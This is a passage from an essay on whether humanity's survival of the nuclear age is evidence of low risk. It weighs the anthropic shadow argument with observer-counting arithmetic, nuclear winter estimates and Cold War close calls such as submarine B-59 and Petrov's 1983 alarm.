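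This can be confusing when the future is large. Suppose each surviving world goes on to have another trillion people. On SSA with everybody included, people living just after the Cold War should favour low risk by only 1.1 to 1, so the anthropic shadow seems to have returned. But people before the Cold War should have favoured high risk by 82 to 1. Survival has again shifted the odds by a factor of 90, just enough to outweigh those very gloomy starting odds. Anyone who accepts the starting odds should worry about asteroids and pandemics for the same reason, so they are not a specific objection to using the nuclear record as evidence.

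Adding more people from before the war has the opposite effect. If 100 billion people had lived before it in each world, instead of one billion, the ratio would be 89 to 1, almost the same as SIA's. Lukas Finnveden noted in the discussion of Thomas's paper that a large enough background population makes the difference between SSA and SIA as small as you like. He also added a second planet with the same unknown risk to Trammell's two-year example. Under SSA, the probability of the higher risk is then 38.5 percent, compared with 35.7 percent under SIA. As more planets are added, the SSA figure would rise toward a limit of about 41 percent.

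### What the narrow class requires

To get from 41 percent back to 50, you need a reference class that excludes everyone who lived before the danger. It's hard to find a good reason to exclude them. Trammell doubted that anyone had ever argued for such a class, and Finnveden called it a "pretty wild" one to assume. Finnveden also searched the paper by Ćirković and colleagues and found that it mentions neither reference classes nor SSA.

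The narrow reference class, which includes only people living after the Cold War, has strange consequences for anyone who lived through the war itself. A woman who was thirty in 1950 was already an observer, but she wasn't yet in that class. When the Cold War ended, she would have had to switch to the narrow class and discard everything she had learned by surviving. If she had planned ahead, she would have decided against switching.

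If we may narrow the class of observers whenever we like, we can dismiss any other evidence in the same way. Suppose you see a coin land heads a hundred times in a row. In a large enough universe, somebody will see this happen with a fair coin. If your class contains only people who have just seen a hundred heads, you were certain to see them too, and you have no reason to suspect the coin. Nobody reasons like this about coins, and it isn't clear why nuclear war should be different. A defender of the narrow class can reply that tails wouldn't have killed you, as a nuclear war could have. That's true, but the narrow class also leaves out people who lived before 1945, and the Cold War didn't kill them either.

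Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, has written that anthropic conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of reference class. He used this test to dismiss the doomsday argument. The anthropic shadow does worse on the test, since its ratio ranges from 1 to 48 depending on which observers are counted.

The narrow class isn't enough by itself, either, because all the worlds must also share the same risk. In Garisto's version of the prison, the small and large blocks both exist, and each has one prisoner in a cell numbered 2. A prisoner who sees that number should therefore give the two blocks even odds. The coin is irrelevant because he is only asking which block he is in.

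With the same change, survival is again evidence that the risk was low. Suppose the universe contains 100 high-risk worlds and 100 low-risk ones, and that one high-risk world and 90 low-risk worlds survive. Even if you count only people who live after the Cold War, 90 out of every 91 of them live in a low-risk world, so you probably do too.

So it matters what we are unsure about. If the danger depended on something common to all the worlds, such as how people behave under extreme fear, then either all the worlds are dangerous or all are safe, and the shadow is at least possible. If it depended on something that varies between them, such as who was in charge or how well engineers built a particular switch, then survival is evidence that we live in one of the safer worlds. Both kinds of cause presumably played a part in the Cold War, so even someone who insists on the narrow class should usually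 learn something from our survival.

In a single world, the narrow class doesn't produce a shadow. If everyone dies, nobody is in the class, so that possibility drops out. That leaves one surviving history with high risk for every ninety with low risk. To get back to even odds, you would need a different rule, which Trammell describes. Under that rule, you first fix the date at which you live and then pick a world from those with somebody alive at that date, keeping the original 50 percent for each level of risk. Trammell didn't think anyone endorsed this rule.

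### The nuclear fine-tuning argument

The most direct attempt to apply many worlds to nuclear war is the *nuclear fine-tuning argument*, which a philosophy undergraduate published online in 2022. The student borrows it from the debate about God and the constants of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine tuning*, many physicists and philosophers use a multiverse rather than a designer to explain why the constants suit life. If there are enough universes with different constants, at least one was likely to suit life, and we could only have found ourselves in a universe that does.

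The student thinks careful nuclear policy corresponds to the designer. People see that there has been no nuclear war and conclude that deterrence and safety measures must work well, but the record contains a series of near misses. If each of four famous ones had an even chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe all four times was only about 6 percent. If there are many worlds, it is not surprising that some were this lucky, and most of the people around to discuss it will be living in those worlds.

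The student supposes that 95 percent of worlds suffered a global nuclear catastrophe before 2020, and that it cut the population of those worlds by 95 percent. For every hundred people who would have been alive in the 2020s without nuclear war, five live in worlds that escaped and slightly fewer than five live in ruined ones. So about half the people alive in the 2020s would live in worlds that had no nuclear war. The student concludes that if many worlds block the inference from fine-tuning to God, they also block the inference from survival to low risk. The student is more than 95 percent sure of this conclusion, but only about 60 percent sure that most worlds with nuclear deterrence end in catastrophe.

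The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that our position wouldn't be very surprising if the risk was high. We also have to ask how surprising it would be if the risk was low. If an undamaged world has eight billion people, a 95 percent risk leaves an average of 0.4 billion people per world living in the 2020s with no nuclear war behind them. With a 5 percent risk, the average is 7.6 billion, or nineteen times as many people in our position.

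This difference nearly disappears if you count only people living in the 2020s, the class the student mainly uses. About 51 percent of them have no nuclear war in their past if the risk was high, compared with nearly all of them if it was low, a ratio of only about two to one. The student considers the objection that the class should include people from other times, and replies that we still shouldn't be surprised to live in the 2020s, because even at high risk the average world would have 0.78 billion people in 2020, after all the wars, compared with a billion in 1820. Again, this leaves out the low-risk case. At a 5 percent risk, the average world would have about 7.6 billion people in 2020, so even a class that includes the nineteenth century makes our position considerably more likely if the risk was low.

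### Do other worlds explain why this one survived?

The argument also faces an objection that the philosopher Ian Hacking raised in 1987 against some versions of the multiverse argument. A man walks into a casino, sees somebody throw five sixes at once, and concludes that the players must have been throwing dice all evening. Hacking called this the *inverse gambler's fallacy*. Earlier throws made no difference to the one the man saw. Roger White extended the objection in 2000, arguing that other universes may make it more likely that some universe supports life, but not that this one does.

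Applied to the Cold War, the objection is that other Earths had no effect on what happened on ours. If our Earth had a 1 percent chance of surviving, it would have had the same chance with a million others beside it. We also know that this Earth survived, which is more specific than knowing that some Earth did.

Defenders of the multiverse reply that the man in the casino is a bad model for us, because he could have walked in on any throw, while we couldn't have found ourselves in a universe without life. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, explains the disagreement with a pair of dice that somebody will roll either once or a million times:

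1. You walk into the room just before a roll and see a double six. This is no evidence about the number of rolls. It is Hacking's case.
2. You are asleep, and a friend will wake you only if a double six comes up. You wake up. This favours a million rolls by 36 to 1, since a double six was almost certain in a million rolls and had a 1 in 36 chance in one. P. J. McGrath proposed a case like this in 1988.
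3. There may be many sleepers. Each has her own partner who rolls once, and each wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six. You wake up. This is no evidence that there are other sleepers. White thinks that our position is like this.

Bradley argues that what matters is how we came to have the evidence, and that Hacking was mistaken to focus on how specific it is. He thinks we are in McGrath's position, because only universes with suitable constants can contain observers, and because we could have existed in a different universe. White had objected that we were not "disembodied spirits" waiting for some universe that could accommodate us. Peter Epstein replied in 2017 that we were not spirits watching this particular universe and hoping it would turn out well, either.

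Philosophers still disagree about whether arguments for many universes commit the inverse gambler's fallacy. *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) accepts that the fallacy is real but argues that the usual arguments don't commit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell proved in 2022 that a wide range of methods for handling this kind of evidence give the multiverse at least some support. Others defend the principle behind Hacking's charge, that we must use all the evidence we have. Simon Friederich suspects that the question has no definite answer.

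We can assess the nuclear argument without settling this dispute, because Hacking, White and Bradley want to know how many rolls there were, while for the Cold War we want to know whether the dice were loaded. Suppose the dice are either fair or always land on double six, and you know there were a million rolls. In McGrath's case, you were practically certain to wake up whether the dice were fair or loaded, so waking up is no evidence about them. In White's case, you had only a 1 in 36 chance of waking up if your partner's dice were fair, so waking up favours loaded dice by 36 to 1.

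The student therefore needs us to be in McGrath's position, where a single lucky world anywhere is enough to guarantee that we are here. This is clearly wrong for people who were alive in 1945. They already lived in a particular world, and each of them depended on whether that world survived, just as each of White's sleepers depended on a single roll.

It is less clear for people born later, but Bradley's reply to White doesn't help the student. He argues that your existence requires certain conditions, that these are unlikely to occur in any given universe, and that every extra universe is another chance for them to occur. If that's right, every extra Earth that survives the Cold War is another chance for you to exist. Ninety Earths in a hundred survive if the risk was low and one in a hundred if it was high, so you are much more likely to exist if it was low. Survival is therefore evidence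 of low risk on both White's view and Bradley's.

If there are infinitely many worlds, somebody exactly like you will exist somewhere at any level of risk short of certainty. The student could argue that survival therefore tells us nothing about the risk. But somewhere there will also be somebody exactly like you who has just seen a fair coin land heads a hundred times, so by the same reasoning we couldn't learn anything from coin tosses either.

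The student's comparison with the design argument for God is still fair in one respect. Someone who thinks we know only that life arose *somewhere* has a reason to say we also know only that people survived somewhere. But the people of 1945 already knew which planet they were on, so a person can accept the multiverse as a reply to the design argument without accepting it as a reply to the claim that surviving the Cold War is evidence that early nuclear fears were overblown.

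### When survival carries no information

Putting these results together, survival is no evidence at all about the level of nuclear risk if:

1. A nuclear war would have left nobody alive to observe its aftermath.
2. There really are many worlds, enough that some would survive even at the higher risk.
3. All these worlds share the same unknown risk.
4. SIA is false.
5. SSA is true, with a reference class that includes only people who live after the danger has passed.

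If there are no other worlds, the rule Trammell described has to replace the second, third and fifth assumptions. That rule settles the date first and then restores the original odds. Thomas would reject both approaches because he doesn't think ordinary reasoning about chances should depend on counting observers.

The fifth assumption is the least plausible. The second may well be true, and the fourth is a respectable position, but all five must hold. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they do, and that otherwise Taylor's 90 to 1 is correct. She would leave the probability of high risk at 50 percent if all five hold and lower it to 1.1 percent if they don't. Weighting these two answers by how likely she thinks each case is, she should put the probability of high risk at about 6 percent.

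## What would we expect to see if nuclear war leaves many people alive?

Humanity's survival could be worthless as evidence only if a nuclear war would have left nobody to observe its aftermath, which is a strong assumption. If a war had killed seven billion people, the billion or so survivors would know about it from the ruins around them. We see no such ruins apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that should count as some evidence that early nuclear fears were overblown.

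In *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, Kaufman suggests that we see the peaceful outcome too often by roughly the ratio of our current population to the population there would have been after a war. If a war in 1962 would have led to a world of two billion people today instead of eight, people in peaceful worlds are overrepresented by four to one.

### The size of the effect

To make this exact, we can give the anthropic shadow the conditions that suit it best. There are a great many worlds, all with the same unknown risk, and you are a random draw from everyone alive in any of them today. (If there is only one world, or if SIA is true, the record counts in full however few people survive.) Call the chance of a nuclear war w. The *surviving fraction*, s, is the number of people alive today in a world that had a nuclear war, divided by the number alive in a world that didn't. The chance that you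 find no nuclear war in your past is then

(1 − w) ÷ (1 − w + ws)

Suppose the probability of war, w, is 90 percent and the fraction of people left alive after one, s, is a quarter. Take a hundred worlds that would each have eight billion people without a war. Ten stay at peace and have 80 billion people in total. The other ninety have two billion each, or 180 billion in total. So 80 billion people out of 260 billion, or 31 percent, have no war in their past. If w is 10 percent, the figure is 97 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first, before rounding, gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2 in favour of the lower risk.

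| Surviving fraction (s) | People who see no war if w is 90% | People who see no war if w is 10% | Likelihood ratio in favour of low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 95% | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 31% | 97% | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 99.9% | 1.1 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

In the top row, survival is ordinary evidence, with no shadow. Survival is no evidence about the risk only in the bottom row, though this is nearly true in the row above it. If a quarter of humanity would be left after a nuclear war, someone who started out thinking the two risks equally likely should end up giving the higher one a probability of 24 percent.

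The ratio also depends on how unlikely peace is under the high-risk hypothesis. In Jessica Taylor's version of the shadow argument, humanity dies out in 99 percent of possible worlds. If those worlds instead had a war that left a tenth of the population alive, the peaceful record would favor a 10 percent risk of war over a 99 percent risk by about 11 to 1. This is because, at a 99 percent risk, the survivors would greatly outnumber the people in the 1 percent of worlds that had no war.

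The same calculation works for annual risks. With no anthropic shadow, 77 years without nuclear war favour a risk of 0.1 percent a year over one of 10 percent by about 3,100 to 1. If a quarter of humanity would survive a war, the ratio is about 820 to 1, and if only one person in a hundred would, it is still 34 to 1. These figures assume at most one war per world. If wars kept coming at the same rate, each killing three quarters of the remaining population, the ratio of 820 to 1 would drop to about 8 to 1, though it is hard to see how the survivors could keep building the bombs.

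### Vassar's prediction

In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Taylor relays a related argument from Michael Vassar that someone who accepts the anthropic shadow should expect to find traces of nuclear mass deaths in the past. A nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. So if nuclear war is very likely, and enough people live after the first one, a randomly chosen person is probably one of them.

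If 90 percent of worlds had a nuclear war and a quarter of humanity survived in each of them, 69 percent of people alive today across all worlds would have a nuclear war in their history. Being one of the others is not amazing luck, but it is still more surprising than it would be if the danger had been small. This weakens the argument, often made using the shadow, that the danger was enormous and we can't see it because we are among the lucky ones.

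Most people would have a nuclear war in their past if s is greater than (1 − w) ÷ w, where w is the chance of war and s is the share of people who survive it. If the chance of war is 90 percent, more than one in nine people must survive. If it is 99 percent, slightly more than one in a hundred is enough.

### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

Estimates of the death toll range "from none to Earth's population", according to Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on the subject for decades, in the abstract of an October lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He thinks explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions, and that environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many again, mostly because farming would collapse.

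The effect on farming depends on smoke. Nuclear weapons set cities on fire, and a big enough fire can lift soot into the stratosphere. No rain washes it out there, so it may block sunlight for years. In the resulting *nuclear winter*, the ground cools, rainfall drops, and harvests fail in countries that nobody attacked.

A team led from Rutgers University published the best-known recent estimates in 2022. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model, used the results to drive models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed. They assumed a population of 6.7 billion, the 2010 figure for the countries they studied. The last two columns below use their numbers and subtract deaths from both the bombs and starvation. This counts some people twice, since the bombs would kill some of those who would otherwise have starved.

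| Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share left alive | Likelihood ratio, w of 10% against 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 96% | 8.7 |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 85% | 7.9 |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 67% | 6.5 |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 60% | 6.0 |
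| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 15% | 2.3 |

The bottom row shows a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with China also under attack. The other rows show wars between India and Pakistan. In the worst case, cropland cools by almost 15°C at the peak and calories from the world's main crops fall by about 90 percent within three or four years, but a billion people survive.

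Some of the team's assumptions raise the estimated toll. The team assumed that countries would stop trading food altogether, and left out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that grow with little light. If people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food evenly across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. It would be unwise to count on this, because hundreds of millions of people are undernourished today even though there is plenty of food. But the team also left out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would raise the toll.

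The bigger dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), a study from the Los Alamos laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan, starting from the fireball and the spread of the fire. It found small, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. An earlier study by researchers at Rutgers, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research had found a global nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a bomb on a crowded city.

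A third group modelled the same war, with a hundred 15-kiloton weapons, in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated the individual smoke plumes, then fed the soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, the world cools by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burn, but there is little or no effect if the fires start only in suburbs. Dense cities have far more fuel in a small area, which helps explain both earlier results. The amount of cooling therefore depends partly on where people aim the weapons.

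Reisner and his co-authors did not model an all-out war. If such a war also caused no nuclear winter, and the only deaths were the 360 million direct ones in the bottom row, about 95 percent of humanity would survive and the likelihood ratio would be 8.6. That survival rate is surely too optimistic, because fallout and the collapse of hospitals, transport and trade would kill many more. The ratio for an all-out war with today's weapons is therefore probably between 2.3 and 8.6, even on the assumptions most favorable to the shadow.

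The US Congress asked for an independent review of the question, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes it as a consensus study of everything except fallout. The review doesn't settle the dispute, because the committee did no modelling and gave no death toll. Its members found uncertainty at every step from the choice of targets to the response of society, and they stress that it accumulates. They know least about how cities burn and how people would behave afterwards. They propose that future studies model four wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. They also think a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than the whole arsenal assumed in some earlier studies.

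More recent work has mostly added to the list of harms. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports modelling in which a fairly small war in the tropics damages the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the extra ultraviolet light after a regional war would cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, which is far too few to change s.

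The most pessimistic recent assessment comes from a Lancet commission of 37 experts. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that the commission ranks nuclear war among the two gravest of 17 threats to health and thinks it could end humanity "as we know it". *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) uses the phrase "extinction potential". A war that left one person in ten alive would certainly end humanity as we know it, but in the formula it would be very different from extinction.

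Extinction should still get some weight, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an all-out war would kill everyone in every world where it happened, and an 80 percent chance that it would leave a fifth of humanity alive. The likelihood ratio is 2.0, compared with 2.7 if she were certain that a fifth would survive. The record is weaker evidence for her, but she should still learn from it.

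A new UN study may produce a better estimate. The physicians' organisation IPPNW (2026) says the UN General Assembly has set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, for the first comprehensive UN study in nearly four decades. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) said the panel was still updating the science.

### Cold War arsenals and decades of regrowth

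These estimates are for modern wars, but the early fears were about the Cold War. At its peak, the world's nuclear stockpile was several times as large as it is now. The National Academies note that many older studies looked at wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer match any real arsenal. Those scenarios did roughly match the arsenals of the 1980s, so the surviving fraction in a 1983 war might have been below 15 percent.

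It's unclear how much lower. Once there is enough smoke to block most of the sunlight, adding more makes less difference, so ten times as many warheads wouldn't make the sky ten times as dark. But if only one person in twenty would have been left, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.4, and a believer in the shadow can fairly say that most of the evidence is gone.

That defence is much weaker for the first years of the nuclear age. In 1950 nobody had a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had only just tested its first atomic bomb. A war then would have been horrific, but most of humanity would have survived and remembered it. People could therefore check a prediction of nuclear war in the early 1950s almost as easily as a weather forecast.

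The other complication is that s depends on the number of people alive today, and the survivors of an early war would have had decades to have children. Their population growth would raise s only if it were faster than ours. World population has risen from a little over three billion in 1962 to a little over eight billion now, or by about 1.5 percent a year. Suppose a war in 1962 had killed 80 percent of people and left about 630 million. If their numbers had then grown by 1 percent a year, there would be about 1.2 billion people today and s would be 0.14. At 2 percent, s would be 0.27, and at 3 percent, 0.5.

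Either could have happened. People in poor farming societies often have large families, and there would have been a lot of empty land, but much of it might have been contaminated, and there would have been little medicine. The likelihood ratios for those three growth rates are 2.3, 3.3 and 5.2, so regrowth affects the shadow but neither removes it nor completely restores it.

### One bomb, or a regional war

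Most of this uncertainty disappears if we ask about smaller wars. *Limited nuclear use* means the use of one or a few nuclear weapons in war, or a regional nuclear war. Either would leave most of humanity alive. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs killed up to 200,000 people by the end of 1945, according to IPPNW, out of a world population of more than two billion. For an attack on that scale, s is 0.9999. For the smallest war in the Rutgers estimates, s is about 0.96, which lowers the likelihood ratio only from 9 to 8.7.

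Nobody could have missed such an event, either. Besides making the news, it would have affected economies almost everywhere. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a "limited" exchange could send food prices soaring and bring down water and power systems far outside the blast zone.

As of December 2026, there has been no limited nuclear use since August 1945, despite the war with Iran and the nuclear danger the UN secretary-general warned of in August (Massoud, 2026, *World in most dangerous nuclear era in decades, UN chief warns*). In IPPNW's December 3 address to a UN conference on the nuclear ban treaty, its co-president listed the victims of the two 1945 bombings and of more than 2,000 nuclear tests, but of no later attack.

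We can therefore treat these 81 years as almost entirely ordinary evidence. (We count from 1945 because even a country with the only bombs can use one.) If the annual risk of limited use had been 5 percent, the chance of getting this far without any would be 1.6 percent. At 2 percent it would be 19 percent, and at 1 percent it would be 44 percent. As with nuclear war in general, the record rules out high risks and is consistent with worrying ones, but here the other outcomes would have left witnesses.

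This also affects the argument about all-out war, because s, the surviving fraction in the formula, is an average over every nuclear war that might have happened. Suppose the chance of some nuclear use was 90 percent, and that half the time it would have escalated until nobody was left, and otherwise it would have stopped after a few bombs. Then s is about 0.5, and the likelihood ratio is 5.2. If four out of five uses would have escalated to extinction, the ratio is still 2.7. The shadow can hide the danger only if almost every nuclear war would have killed almost everyone.

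Defenders of the anthropic shadow have a good answer to part of this, which is that some routes to all-out nuclear war don't pass through a small one. If a radar operator mistakes something for a massive attack and his government fires everything it has, the war has no limited stage at which it might have stopped. The lack of limited nuclear use is poor evidence about that route, so we have to rely on the fraction of people who would survive an all-out war. But many of the nuclear wars people have feared would probably have started small, including one between India and Pakistan in 1999 and one over Kherson in 2022.

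The record also doesn't prove that a limited war would stay limited. Leaders may have avoided using even one bomb because they expected it to lead to the use of thousands.

### Readers in the target countries

Some people reply that the average surviving fraction is the wrong number for them, because missiles would not fall evenly over the Earth. In the worst Rutgers scenario, the food available in the United States, Russia and China falls by around 99 percent, while Australia keeps much more of its wheat. IPPNW says that more than 95 percent of people in Finland would lack adequate nutrition within two years of a war that used a fraction of today's weapons. Someone in Chicago or Helsinki should perhaps use the s for their own country, which could be close to zero.

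One forum commenter illustrates this with a family who own a sporting-goods shop in Washington. In a crisis they would stay near the shop to protect it from looters, so a nuclear war would almost certainly kill them. The commenter therefore thinks the peaceful record is weaker evidence for them than for somebody in New Zealand. The New Zealander can take the record at face value, but the family should treat it like results from a drug company that might be hiding its failures.

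The comparison with the drug company doesn't work. A company that hides its failures will report good results whether or not the drug is safe, but the New Zealander would have reported a nuclear war if there had been one, even though the family wouldn't have been alive to read her letter.

The reply also fails under the shadow argument's own assumptions. Suppose that you are a random draw from everyone alive today in all the worlds, and that a nuclear war leaves a fifth of humanity alive but only 1 percent of Americans. You find that you are an American and that there has been no war. Americans make up about 4 percent of the people in a peaceful world, so the chance of finding both is 4 percent of the chance of finding yourself in a peaceful world. The 4 percent is the same whether w is 90 percent or 10 percent, so it cancels, and the likelihood ratio is 2.7, the same as for a New Zealander.

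An American who looks only at other Americans gets a ratio of 1.1 because she leaves out the evidence that she is an American. If nuclear wars are common, most people alive today live in ruined worlds with hardly any Americans. With these numbers, she is about 2.5 times as likely to be an American if the risk is low, and multiplying 2.5 by 1.1 gives 2.7 again. As with Thomas's volcanoes, the filter seems to weaken the evidence only if you ignore the fact that you passed through it.

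If she insisted on taking her nationality as given, she would be like a Jack who refused to agree with Jill. She would have to keep disagreeing with a New Zealander who knows all the same facts.

### Fewer people to ask the question

Another reply builds on a guess by a commenter quoted earlier that, after a war with a billion deaths, only a tenth as many people would be interested in observer selection effects. If you are a random draw from the people who ask such questions, the surviving fraction that matters is 0.1, so it doesn't help much that most of humanity would survive.

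On those assumptions, the likelihood ratio depends heavily on the guess for s. If a war kills one billion of the world's eight billion people, s is about 0.88 and the ratio is 8.1. With an s of 0.1, the ratio falls to 1.9.

The guess is plausible enough, but the calculation makes the same mistake as the American's. You didn't start out knowing that you would be someone who reads about anthropic reasoning. If such people are rare after a nuclear war, finding that you are one of them is evidence that nuclear wars are rare, and including that evidence brings the ratio back to 8.1.

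Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow can say they are reasoning only about people who are asking this question, but there is no obvious place to stop narrowing the group.

### George VI's siblings

*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, the post about the Facebook thread, shows where this reasoning leads with an example about King George VI of the United Kingdom, who had five siblings. If you asked why he didn't have six, somebody could answer that you know he had five, and nobody who knows this could exist in a world where he had six. A person very like you might exist there, but she would know something different. So in a sense, a sixth sibling would have ruled out your existence just as a nuclear war would have.

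Nobody accepts this as an explanation of the size of the royal family. If it worked, it would explain every fact you know, since you could never have been someone who knew that the fact was false. It would also make evidence impossible, as the narrow reference class did in the example of the hundred heads in a row.

Several commenters objected that a nuclear war would greatly change how many people could ask about it, whereas the number of siblings George VI had doesn't affect how many people can ask about them. One suggested an experiment to prove this. In it, 101 people sit in dark rooms, 100 in a group labelled "no WW3" and one in a group labelled "WW3". Someone then flips a coin to decide whether to clone the king a new sibling, and tells everyone the result. The result doesn't change anyone's odds of being in the war group, which remain 1 to 100.

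The commenters are right, and the formula reflects the difference. An extra sibling leaves the world's population unchanged, so s is 1 and there is no shadow. But a defender who gives this answer has agreed that nuclear war is special because of the number of people it removes, so he has to count the people it leaves. The sibling argument was absurd because it left out people who are alive but different from him, so he can't ignore survivors who don't read philosophy or aren't American.

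The post also objects to the broader view that selection favours histories without great setbacks. If we should expect to find ourselves in a world that avoided the Third World War because more people live in such worlds, we need to explain why our world had the first two. A commenter makes a similar point about Native Americans. There would presumably be many more of them today if Europeans had never colonised the Americas, so by this reasoning a Native American should expect to find that colonisation never happened, despite the overwhelming evidence that it did.

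Survivors of a disaster can see it in their history. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population, and people would find a war that deadly in their past about as often as such wars happen. They would find a nuclear war that killed half of humanity only slightly less often. If such a war had a 90 percent chance of happening, then across all the possible histories, 82 percent of the people alive today would know that it had happened.

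## Do the close calls show luck or safety?

A count of years without a nuclear war doesn't show how close any of those years came to one. People who think humanity was lucky therefore point to *close calls*, incidents and crises that they say nearly caused a nuclear war. Chatham House (2022), a foreign policy institute in London, acknowledges that analysts disagree about which incidents qualify. Judging a close call requires asking what else would have had to go wrong before it became a war.

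### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the missile crisis, American ships and planes had hunted one of them, B-59, until its batteries ran down and it had to surface. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. His 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, describes temperatures of 50°C below deck, planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinding searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells.

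The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed what probably happened next. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him. Nobody passed the order on to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

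A simpler version of the story reached a wide audience in 2002. *Papers*, a Lawrence Journal-World report from that year, quotes the Archive's director as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". But none of the men who say that Savitsky called for the torpedo was on the tower to hear him. Arkhipov was there, and his talk mentions neither the order nor his own part in stopping it. He said that the searchlights left Savitsky unable to give any orders, and that once Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the planes were firing past the boat. Arkhipov had a motive to play down the incident because he thought the press had raised it to disgrace Soviet commanders. Even so, he said that a captain in that position could have dived on instinct, and that once under water nobody would have asked whether the planes had been aiming at the boat or around it.

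For this to become a nuclear war, the order had to reach the torpedo crew, they had to fire, and Washington had to answer with nuclear weapons. If each step had an even chance, there was a one in four chance of a nuclear explosion at sea and a one in eight chance of a wider nuclear war. Nobody knows the real figures, but a wider war had to be less likely than an explosion at sea.

### The NORAD alarm of 1979

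On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a massive Soviet strike. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the cause was test software that got into the live display in a way engineers couldn't reproduce. The press had blamed a training tape loaded by mistake.

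*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified White House memos, is the best evidence of how far the alarm went. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that officers had noticed anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them did not, and satellites had detected no launches. Senior officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, decided in less than six minutes that the attack was false, and saw no need to call a Missile Attack Conference, the next level up, which includes the president. Nobody put American nuclear forces on higher alert.

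The computer failure was bad, but it was several steps away from a war. The officers would have had to disregard their own satellites and radars, and then the president would have had to do the same and order a launch within minutes.

In a more frightening version, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning and told that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling the president when he heard that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this call to 9 November 1979, but NTI's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* dates it to 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. The November date is hard to reconcile with Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, which says that day's alarm began shortly before nine in the morning. If the call happened as Brzezinski told it, one of these alarms came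 closer to reaching Carter than Brown's memo suggests, but it isn't clear which.

### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had no radar or telescope data to confirm the launches, but the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

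Petrov later put the odds that the missiles were real, not the odds of nuclear war, at "50/50". If he had reported them as real, the decision would have passed to the warning system's headquarters, then to the General Staff, and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. According to Chatham House, the satellite warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, in which case Petrov's job was to advise and he couldn't have blocked them. The Soviets also seem to have planned to launch under attack rather than on warning, which probably meant waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig (2025), in a chapter on Soviet false alarms, argues that we can only understand the danger of such incidents by looking at doctrine and command procedures.

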